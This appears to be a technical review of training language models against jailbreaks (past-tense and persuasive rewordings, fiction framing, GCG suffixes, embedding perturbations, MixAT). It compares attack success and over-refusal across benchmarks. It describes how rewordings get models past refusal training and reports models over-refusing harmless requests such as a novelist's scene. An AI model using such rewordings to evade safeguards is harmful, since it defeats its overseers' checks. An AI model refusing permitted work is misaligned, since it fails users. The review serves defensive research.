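# Training language models on adversarial paraphrases: robustness to jailbreaks and the cost on harmless requests

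## How models are trained on reworded prompts and how they are tested

Adversarial paraphrase training aims to make a language model keep refusing harmful requests when they are reworded. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help, and this mostly works when the requests are plainly worded, but it works much less well when the same requests are disguised. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that refuses a direct request for help building a bomb, but complies when the user seeks the same information by asking for realistic fiction about building one.

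A prompt like this, which gets a model to give harmful help it would refuse if asked plainly, is a *jailbreak*. The plain bomb question is the *clean prompt*, and the fictional version is a *wrapped prompt* because it surrounds the clean prompt with other text.

Training the model on disguised requests as well may stop the disguises in the training data, but it is less clear that it stops new ones. It may also cause *over-refusal*, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a novelist might ask for a scene in which a bomb squad clears a railway station. This request is harmless, but it shares a topic and a fictional frame with the jailbreak. A model that has learned to refuse anything with a bomb and a story in it will refuse the novelist too.

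### Refusal training and three ways around it

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt $x$, it gives a response $y$, made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a desired response, and each training step shifts $\theta$ so that the desired response becomes more probable. In refusal training the prompts are harmful and the desired response declines to help.

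This procedure doesn't determine which features of the prompt the model learns to base its refusals on, which could be the aim of the request or a few alarming words. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *XSTest* that a version of Meta's Llama 2 answered a question about where to buy a can of coke with a lecture on illegal substances. They attributed such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases. If they are right, jailbreaks and over-refusal may have a common cause, because a model that relies on surface wording can both comply with reworded harmful requests and refuse harmless ones that contain alarming words.

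An attacker can change a prompt in roughly three ways.

An *adversarial paraphrase* is a rewording that keeps a prompt's aim and that an attacker chooses because it changes the model's response. Software can produce these in bulk. One common method, PAP, uses a language model to rewrite the request with 40 persuasion strategies. Another, PAIR, repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target model's responses.

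Added framing leaves the request mostly intact and surrounds it with a role-play, a story or a statement about the user. The bomb request presented as fiction is an example.

Machine-optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, usually gibberish to a human reader, that a search algorithm appends to a request to make a harmful reply more likely. The best-known algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that it takes 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce one attack prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters.

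In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) classify both reworded and framed prompts as "prompt-level" attacks, and suffixes as "token-level" attacks. The line between rewording and framing is blurry anyway, since turning a question into a scene from a novel does some of both.

### Training against the worst case

The standard recipe for hardening a model comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

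$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \big[ L_{\text{worst}}(x, y) \big], \qquad \text{with} \quad L_{\text{worst}}(x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta, y; \theta).$$

Here $x$ is an image from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its correct label, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make; for images, it limits how much any pixel may change. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the average loss over images low even after that change. In practice, a program alternates between searching for a bad perturbation and taking an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. *Adversarial training* is training of this kind, on the inputs found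 to make the model fail worst.

A low value of this objective gives a guarantee only for changes inside $\mathcal{S}$. In practice, the search only approximates the inner maximum, so the guarantee also depends on how close the search gets to the worst case.

Moving this to text raises two difficulties. One is choosing $\mathcal{S}$. With images, a small numerical change leaves the content alone. With text, swapping "bomb" for "birdhouse" changes one word and makes the request harmless, while rewriting every word may leave the aim exactly where it was. So researchers have to pick a set by hand. *MIXAT* (2025) lays the main options side by side: all rewordings of the request, the request plus any suffix of a given length, or a small region around the request's embeddings. (Embeddings are the vectors of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model.)

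Searching for attack prompts is also difficult. Tokens are discrete, so an algorithm cannot raise the loss gradually by making tiny changes to a prompt, which is why GCG takes so long. Embeddings are continuous vectors, so they can be changed this way. Finding an *embedding perturbation*, a small numerical change to those vectors, takes much less computation than finding an attack prompt, but the result need not match any text a user could type.

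Many projects skip the inner search and fine-tune on attack prompts prepared beforehand. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) classifies this as dataset augmentation, because the prompts do not adapt as the model changes. *MIXAT* tested the effect of generating all the training attacks against the original Llama 3 8B instead of against the model as it trained. The share of harmful requests for which at least one test attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%.

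### The three-part loss for language models

A classifier has a short list of possible labels. A chat model can produce any text at all, which makes "the loss" harder to define. Pushing down the probability of one particular set of bomb instructions achieves little if the model can phrase the same instructions in countless other ways. Mazeika and colleagues therefore combined three terms, and most later work uses some variant of them. In Fu and Wang's notation, training solves

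$$\min_{\theta} \Big\{ -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\tilde{y})\in D^{(h)}} \big[ \log p_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid\hat{x}^*) + \log\left(1 - p_\theta(y\mid\hat{x}^*)\right) \big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D^{(u)}} \log p_\theta(y\mid x) \Big\},$$

$$\text{where } \hat{x}^* \text{ is the prompt } \hat{x} \text{ in } \mathcal{B}(x,y) \text{ with the highest } p_\theta(y\mid\hat{x}).$$

Each triple in the harmful dataset $D^{(h)}$ contains a harmful prompt $x$ (the clean bomb question), a harmful response $y$ (the start of the instructions) and a safe response $\tilde{y}$ (a refusal). The second line is the attack, which searches the permitted set $\mathcal{B}$ for $\hat{x}^*$, the version of the prompt that makes the model most likely to produce the instructions. That version might be the fiction frame.

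Training then uses that version of the prompt. The term with $\tilde{y}$, the "toward" loss, raises the probability of the refusal. The term with $1 - p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x}^*)$, the "away" loss, lowers the probability of the harmful response. The away loss is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.9 and about 0.01 when it is 0.01, at which point the loss can hardly fall further. The variant in *MIXAT* minimises $\log p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x}^*)$ directly. This quantity has no lower bound, so training keeps pushing the probability down long after the harmful response has become improbable.

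The last term is meant to preserve ordinary behaviour through plain fine-tuning on a utility dataset $D^{(u)}$ of normal instructions and good answers. Mazeika and colleagues used UltraChat, a general collection of conversations.

This utility term protects only the behaviour its dataset covers. If $D^{(u)}$ contains recipes, essays and coding help but nothing like the novelist's bomb-squad scene, no part of the loss goes up when the model starts refusing the novelist. Irpan and colleagues describe the usual fix, which is to add harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with proper answers. Readers need to know whether an experiment did this to interpret its over-refusal numbers.

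### Two possible training targets

The formula leaves open where the safe response $\tilde{y}$ comes from.

One option is to write the target response in advance. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), the training method in *HarmBench*, uses the same fixed refusal string for every attack. In the running example, the model learns to answer the request for bomb fiction with that refusal. This approach is simple and does not rely on the model already behaving well, but somebody has to write or collect the responses, and they can become outdated. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The developer's policy may change, so that training on the responses teaches the old rules, or the responses may come from an older, weaker model, so that training on them lowers the quality of the new one.

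The other option is to use the model's own response to the clean prompt. This is *consistency training*, which teaches a model to respond to a wrapped or reworded prompt as it responds to the clean one. In the version that works on outputs, a developer asks the model the plain bomb question, saves the refusal, and then fine-tunes the model to give that same refusal to the fictional version. Because the current model wrote the refusal, it matches the model's current style and policy.

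Consistency training could lead to fewer refusals of harmless requests than training on a fixed refusal. A model asked plainly what a bomb squad does at a railway station will probably explain. Training it to give the same explanation when the question is set inside a story teaches it that the story is no reason to refuse, which a fixed refusal cannot teach. Whether consistency training does teach this depends on the training pairs. For their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. This made sense, because a model that answered a harmful clean prompt would otherwise learn to answer the wrapped version too. But it also meant that every example taught the model to refuse, whichever target was used, and the two targets differed in who wrote the refusal.

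Consistency training also takes its wrappers from a list. Unless someone adds an inner maximization step, it does not search for the wrapper that would work best against the current model.

### Scoring the attacks

The usual measure of robustness to jailbreaks is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer from the model. Computing it requires a set of harmful requests and a judge, usually another language model, to decide which answers are harmful.

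HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 200 are ordinary self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a supporting passage of context, and 110 include an image. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model judges the answers to all but the copyright requests. It counts an answer as a success if the tested model clearly tried to do what was requested, even if the result is malicious code that does not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to measure a model's safeguards separately from its general competence.

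Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, provide a smaller set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. The harmless requests help show whether a defence merely reacts to keywords, though the team acknowledges that some of them are borderline. The team chose Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt as the judge, and it agreed with the majority of three human experts on 90.7% of 300 test cases.

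Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, thought that most judges were too easily satisfied. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, all with answers that a person could check, but other researchers mostly borrow its judge. That judge is a language model with a scoring guide. It decides whether the response refuses, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the response is. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the full formula, including the rescaling of the two ratings:

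$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8},$$

with $r = 1$ for a refusal and $0$ otherwise, $s$ for specificity and $c$ for convincingness. Suppose the model answers the fiction prompt with a tense story in which a character fiddles with wires and the reader learns nothing usable. The judge might give $s = 1$ and $c = 3$, for a score of 0.25. A story with complete working instructions would get 5 and 5, and a score of 1. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would treat the two stories alike, which is one reason why scores from different papers are hard to compare.

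An average over attacks can understate how many harmful requests are vulnerable, because different attacks break different requests. *Worst-case ASR* is the share of harmful requests that at least one attack in a set breaks. In *MIXAT*, the best single attack on the undefended Llama 3 8B succeeded on 82.5% of requests, while at least one attack in the set succeeded on 90%. Adding attacks can raise this figure but never lower it, so two worst-case figures are comparable only if they come from the same set of attacks.

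How the attack prompts were produced matters as much as how many there are. A *static attack* is fixed in advance, without access to the defended model, such as replaying last year's fiction frames against this year's model. An *adaptive attack* is optimised against the defended model itself, with the attacker trying a new frame when one fails. Chao and colleagues hold that a proper test of a defence needs adaptive attacks, and that prompts carried over from undefended models give only a lower bound on the worst-case rate. They were writing about filters and similar add-ons, but the reasoning applies equally to trained models, because an attacker who can use the old prompts and search for new ones can never do worse than one limited to the old prompts.

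Even an adaptive attack tests only one kind of change to a prompt. R2D2 trains on GCG suffixes, and when Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG against the finished model, it succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. *MIXAT* later tested the same model with persuasive rewordings, which succeeded on 65% of requests. The sample was 40 requests, so each one moves the figure by 2.5 points, but the gap is too large to be noise, and it shows that R2D2's resistance to suffixes did not extend to paraphrases.

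### Scoring the harmless requests

XSTest is the older of the two main tests for over-refusal. It has 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types, that use alarming words innocently, such as how to kill a Python process or build a weapon in Minecraft. Another 200 unsafe questions, made by small edits to the safe ones, are there to identify models that simply answer everything. Röttger and colleagues sorted responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which covers answers that scold the user before helping. The Llama 2 chat model with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%.

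By 2024, newer models could pass nearly all of XSTest. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a harder and much larger machine-generated replacement. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each into five that sound harmful but are not. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, plus 600 toxic ones to identify models that answer everything. Most papers report results on a subset of about 1,000 prompts, each of which at least three leading models had refused. This subset is useful for comparing models, or one model before and after training, but because its prompts were chosen for being refused, a 30% refusal rate on it does not mean that users see 30% of their requests refused.

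Cui and colleagues also found that, across 32 models, those that rejected more toxic prompts rejected more safe ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models. The two studies tested different sets of models, but part of the disagreement probably comes from how they define safety. OR-Bench scores a model as safe when it refuses toxic prompts, so both of its measures reflect how readily a model refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas scored a response to a toxic prompt as unsafe only if the output was itself harmful, so a model could respond by correcting the premise and still score as safe.

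Neither test measures whether a model has kept its general knowledge and abilities, so researchers also use benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects; ARC, a set of school science questions; and MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation.

When a paper reports that a defence preserves accuracy on natural inputs, this can mean either that the model still answers harmless requests or that its answers are still correct. The first can fall sharply while the second barely changes. After Llama 3 8B was trained with the method in *MIXAT*, its compliance with XSTest's safe questions fell from 98% to 40%, while its MMLU score fell only from 60.8% to 59.1%. Mazeika and colleagues reported an MT-Bench score of 6.0 for R2D2, against 6.5 for a comparable model, and concluded that their training preserved general performance. Later measurements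 in *MIXAT* put R2D2's MMLU score at 56.1%, against 56.2% for Zephyr 7B without this training, but its compliance on XSTest was 33.6%, against 98.8%.

The two kinds of test also miss poor answers to harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest counts any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate, and Irpan and colleagues note that their over-refusal scores likewise record only whether the model refused. MMLU checks correctness, but its exam questions give a model little reason to refuse. A model that wrote the novelist's scene badly, in vague, hedged prose, would not score lower on either kind of test.

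## Training on past-tense and persuasive rewrites

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, showed that a change as small as putting a request in the past tense was enough to get past the refusal training of most leading models of the time. Their attack turns a request for instructions into a question about how people did the thing in the past. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model, to rewrite each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench 20 times, and counted the attack on a request as successful if at least one rewrite got a harmful answer.

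The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. GPT-4 judged the answers, except in the last column.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 | 51 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 | 41 |
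| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 | 65 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 | 50 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 | 50 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 | 56 |

The 20 tries explain only part of the jump, because a single past-tense rewrite worked for 57% of requests on GPT-4o. The pair also tried machine-optimised suffixes that the JailbreakBench team had prepared against a different model. By the Llama judge's labels, these worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o. OpenAI's newer model was therefore far more vulnerable to a new, trivial attack than to a well-known, elaborate one. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained specifically against optimised suffixes, did worst against the past-tense rewrites. Llama 3 8B did best, but it was also the only model run with a system prompt written to encourage refusals.

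The two judges disagree a lot, probably in part because a question about how people used to do something tends to get an answer with more history than instructions. The Llama judge counts an answer as unsafe only if it gives specific details of what the original request asked for. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed the same problem with OpenAI's o1 reasoning models. Many of the o1 answers that the judges counted as harmful were generic, so the score overstates how useful they would be to an attacker.

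### Why the tense mattered

Training data can't include every rewording of every harmful request, so refusal training has to generalise from a few examples of each. Models that learn to refuse in English mostly refuse in other languages too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest, without testing it directly, that a model represents the same idea similarly in two languages but has to distinguish the past tense from the present. A refusal learned on one tense would then not carry over to the other.

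Future-tense rewrites differ from a plain request as much as past-tense ones do, yet they worked less well on every model. The pair suggest that the refusal data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The o1 models' reasoning summaries support the second explanation. In them, the models often acknowledged that a request might be harmful but answered it because it was about the past.

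For most models, the past-tense attack worked on nearly every request about hacking, fraud or economic harm, but less often on requests about harassment, disinformation or sexual content. "Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" suggests that the second group contains more words that signal harm, which remain after the change of tense and are enough to cause a refusal. This fits the suspicion that models base many refusals on alarming words.

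Park, Park and Kang (2025, *ASGuard*) later looked inside four small open-weight models for the cause of the past-tense vulnerability. They compared cases where the past tense had turned a refusal into a harmful answer with cases where the model refused both versions. A few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) showed up only in the first group. Switching these heads off lowered the past-tense attack success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points for randomly chosen heads. Part of the vulnerability can therefore be traced to specific heads, but most of it remained after they were switched off.

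### Fine-tuning on past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix this weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. They paired 394 past-tense rewrites of the first 50 of the 100 requests with a fixed one-line refusal, and mixed these with ordinary conversations from OpenHermes-2.5, a public dataset. They tested the fine-tuned model on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests.

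| Refusals / ordinary conversations in the training data | Past-tense ASR (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2 / 98 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 / 95 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 / 90 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 / 70 | 0 | 61 |

Every run used the same number of refusal examples, but the number of ordinary conversation examples rose from about 900 in the 30/70 mix to about 19,300 in the 2/98 mix. More ordinary conversation made the model refuse fewer harmless requests, but at 2/98 a quarter of the attacks succeeded again. Reducing refusals below 5% of the mix had no meaningful benefit, since the difference between refusing 0% and 2% of harmless requests is one request out of 50.

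The pair say the 2/98 model improves on the existing trade-off, because Llama 3 8B had a slightly higher ASR (27%) and refused 19% of the harmless requests. But this compares two different models, one of which had a system prompt that encourages refusals. The pair also expect more data to improve the trade-off further, which is plausible but untested.

The test requests were not in the training data, so the experiment shows that the protection from fine-tuning extends to new topics. The experiment leaves open whether it extends to new rewordings, because the paper reports results for the fine-tuned models only on direct requests and the past-tense attack, not on the future tense or any other jailbreak.

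The over-refusal figures may also leave out the users most likely to be wrongly refused, because the paper reports no refusal rate for harmless questions in the past tense. For example, a historian who asks how resistance fighters sabotaged railways in the Second World War is asking a past-tense question on an alarming topic, which is the kind of question the model was trained to refuse.

### Later attempts at the same repair

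Park and colleagues repeated two of these mixes on their four models and measured over-refusal with the hard subset of OR-Bench. They also tested their own fix, ASGuard, which first multiplies the output of the tense-related heads by learned factors that push the model towards refusing. It then fine-tunes the rest of the model on refusals with those factors in place, and finally removes the factors. Each cell below gives the past-tense ASR, then the share of harmless prompts refused, both in percent.

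| Model | Untreated | 5/95 mix | 30/70 mix | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 / 28.9 | 21 / 50.8 | 3 / 80.3 | 8 / 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 / 12.9 | 47 / 38.8 | 0 / 98.5 | 8 / 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 / 70.5 | 0 / 89.0 | 0 / 94.9 | 19 / 88.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 / 43.5 | 21 / 57.9 | 8 / 91.8 | 9 / 69.2 |

The 5/95 mix that eliminated the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked less well on Qwen and Gemma. It barely protected Qwen and tripled the model's refusals of harmless prompts. It eliminated the attack on Gemma, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.2% to 43.1%.

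ASGuard looks best on OLMo, where it matched the 30/70 mix on attacks and refused far fewer harmless prompts. On Llama, its results were mostly between those of the two mixes, with fewer successful attacks than one and fewer refusals than the other. Park and colleagues describe the result as a good balance between safety and usefulness. But with ASGuard, all four models refused at least two-thirds of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and Gemma refused 88%.

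The models in the 2024 study are now old, so its success rates are weak evidence about current ones. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on the newer models. Its stricter judge discards irrelevant text, then counts an attack as successful only if the remaining text fully answers the original question.

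### Persuasion as a source of paraphrases

Training on past-tense rewrites covers only one kind of rewording, while persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) cover a much wider range. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science and grouped them under 13 broader strategies. The techniques include logical appeals, endorsements by authorities, storytelling and threats. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on at most 230 examples to rewrite a harmful request using a given persuasion technique.

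The researchers tried all 40 persuasion techniques on each of 50 harmful requests for up to ten rounds, stopping at the first success, so a model could face up to 400 prompts per request. Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each eventually gave harmful answers to at least 92% of the requests. Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2 gave none in three rounds. GPT-4 produced harmful answers sooner than GPT-3.5, and the researchers suggest that a more capable model may understand persuasion better and so respond to it more.

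No single technique was responsible. In an earlier scan of GPT-3.5, logical appeals worked well for getting unauthorised legal advice and less well for political campaigning, where negative emotional appeals did better. Blocking a few techniques would not be enough, so a training set needs to include many.

Recent models resist persuasion much better, though unevenly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one-shot persuasive prompts succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1. These rates are per attempt, whereas Zeng and colleagues counted requests that broke at least once in up to 400 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 40 attempts would break about 70% of requests. The true figure would be lower because successes tend to cluster on the easier requests, but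 a persistent attacker can still break a larger share of requests than the per-attempt rate.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

The obvious defence is to train a model to refuse persuasive paraphrases. *MIXAT* tests this under the name PAP-AT and compares it with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which uses no paraphrases.

CAT comes from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. It trains on embedding perturbations instead of adversarial text. Given a prompt such as the plain bomb question, CAT adds to the embedding of each token $i$ a perturbation $\delta_i$ whose length may not exceed a limit $\epsilon$. It starts from some $\delta$ and improves it in ten steps:

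$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta^{t})\big).$$

Here $y$ is the start of a harmful answer and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step shifts the embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely. The limit $\epsilon$ was between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding, depending on the model. CAT then trains on the perturbed prompt with the three-part loss, using a fixed refusal as the target and UltraChat as the utility data.

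Mazeika and colleagues used an away loss that levels off once the harmful answer is improbable. The CAT team tried this loss but could not find a setting that left a model both robust and reasonably useful, so they used the unbounded version and added cut-offs to keep training from over-optimising it.

Resistance to perturbations that match no real text also helps to some extent against real prompts. Across a few Gemma models that the team trained with a related method, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under suffix attacks were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99). The same fine-tuning without perturbations did not improve robustness.

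The team also noticed that refusals can depend heavily on grammar. HarmBench's requests are mostly commands, and R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained on such requests, had learned to refuse commands. It refused a command to tell a story but complied when asked politely, and it also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions. To test for this problem, the team wrote 40 harmless commands. *MIXAT* reports that R2D2 answered 30% of them, while CAT's version of the same base model answered 97.5%. However, the CAT model answered only 50.8% of the safe questions in XSTest.

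### Combining paraphrases with perturbations

CAT and PAP-AT are weak against different attacks. On Zephyr 7B, an open-weight chat model with little safety training, CAT cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 85% to 5%, but persuasive paraphrases still worked on 40% of requests. PAP-AT cut the success rate of persuasive paraphrases from 87.5% to 2.5%, but GCG still worked on 55% of requests.

MixAT combines the two by placing the perturbation on top of a paraphrase. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of persuasive paraphrases of a request $x$, the attacks it trains on come from the set

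$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

For the bomb question, $x'$ might be a version that appeals to public safety, and $\delta$ then moves that version's embeddings in the direction that makes the model most likely to comply. The paraphrase is meant to take the prompt further from the plain question than small perturbations could, and $\delta$ is meant to cover the area around the paraphrase.

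A mixing parameter $\alpha$ sets how often this happens. For each batch of training examples, the program perturbs paraphrases with probability $\alpha$ and plain harmful requests with probability $1-\alpha$. The default is 0.5, and the paraphrases come at random from all 40 techniques. A simpler alternative, DualAT, switches between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed plain requests without ever combining them:

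$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{DualAT}}(x) = \mathcal{R}(x) \cup \{\, x + \delta \;:\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$, MixAT and DualAT are both CAT with a shorter training schedule. At $\alpha = 1$, DualAT becomes PAP-AT, while MixAT still adds perturbations to the paraphrases. All of these methods train towards the same fixed refusal. A MixAT run on Zephyr cost about $11 in computing.

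### Results on three models

*MIXAT* tested each model on 40 HarmBench requests. Worst-case ASR covers the plain request and six attacks: PAP, PAIR, TAP (a branching relative of PAIR), GCG, human-written jailbreaks, and AutoDAN (which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm). The last two columns give the share of XSTest's safe questions that the model answered and its MMLU score. All figures are percentages.

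| Model and training | Direct | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Worst case | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr 7B**, none | 85.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 56.2 |
| CAT | 2.5 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 | 54.8 |
| PAP-AT | 17.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 | 56.4 |
| DualAT | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 | 56.1 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 | 55.8 |
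| **Llama 3 8B**, none | 25.0 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 60.8 |
| CAT | 0.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 | 58.0 |
| PAP-AT | 22.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 | 60.2 |
| DualAT | 0.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 32.8 | 59.9 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| **Qwen2.5 32B**, none | 10.0 | 60.0 | 97.5 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 81.1 |
| CAT | 0.0 | 27.5 | 65.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 42.0 | 79.7 |
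| PAP-AT | 17.5 | 35.0 | 92.5 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 80.8 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 47.2 | 80.7 |

On the two smaller models, training on paraphrases alone made persuasive paraphrases almost useless and cut the success rates of PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN by more than half. GCG suffixes and human-written jailbreaks remained effective on both models. They succeeded on 55% and 57.5% of requests on Zephyr, which kept its worst-case ASR at 77.5%. The training hardly worked on Qwen. Persuasive paraphrases still succeeded on 35% of requests, human-written jailbreaks succeeded on all of them, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%.

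MixAT did far better on all three models, including against attacks that were not in its training data. On XSTest, however, compliance with safe questions fell by more than half on Llama (to 40%) and Qwen (to 47.2%), and from 98.8% to 74% on Zephyr. MMLU scores barely changed.

Qwen's MT-Bench conversation score fell by similar amounts with all three methods, from 85.4 to 72.4 with CAT, 71.6 with PAP-AT and 70.3 with MixAT. Over-refusal can't explain most of this drop, because the model still answered 92% of XSTest's safe questions after PAP-AT. A likelier cause is something the three methods share, perhaps the UltraChat conversations that were meant to preserve usefulness.

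These numbers can vary widely between runs. When the team generated the attacks three times against the same CAT model, PAIR's success rate was 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. MixAT's results were steadier, with a worst-case ASR over five attacks of 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% in three such runs. Zephyr's worst-case ASR is 12.5% in the paper's text but 15% in its main table, probably because the lower figure leaves out human-written jailbreaks, which the table includes. On 240 requests, without the slow GCG attack, MixAT's worst-case ASR was 6.7%, compared with 56.2% for CAT.

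The XSTest figure for Zephyr is less reliable. Models from three MixAT runs that differed only in random seed answered 88.4%, 74% and 62.8% of the safe questions, with no change in worst-case ASR. The main table reports the middle run, and the team could not explain the spread. One run is therefore not enough to tell whether a variant of MixAT has reduced over-refusal.

The gain in robustness also varies by model. On Mistral 7B, MixAT left worst-case ASR at 52.5%, mostly because GCG still succeeded on 40% of requests, but XSTest compliance still fell from 99.2% to 55.2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, MixAT lowered worst-case ASR to 12.5%. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training data removed much of the remaining vulnerability on two other models, lowering worst-case ASR to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15% on Llama 3 8B. Another team later measured a weaker score for MixAT.

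### How much of the training should use paraphrases

The team trained Zephyr with different values of $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1, which adds a small share of paraphrases, cut worst-case ASR from 75% to 22.5%. At higher values, it varied between 5% and 20% with no clear trend. DualAT had a higher worst-case ASR than MixAT at every value between 0.1 and 0.9 except 0.7, which supports the idea that perturbing the paraphrases improves robustness beyond what alternating between the two attacks achieves.

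The team concluded that $\alpha$ has no significant effect on usefulness. That seems right for MMLU, but the XSTest results contain a pattern that the paper does not discuss:

| Training on Zephyr 7B | Plain harmful requests in the attack data? | XSTest | Worst-case ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, short schedule ($\alpha = 0$) | All | 45.6 | 75.0 |
| MixAT, $\alpha = 0.1$ to $0.9$ | Some | 41.2 to 86.4 | 5.0 to 22.5 |
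| DualAT, $\alpha = 0.1$ to $0.9$ | Some | 47.2 to 62.0 | 15.0 to 72.5 |
| PAP-AT ($\alpha = 1$) | None | 94.0 | 77.5 |
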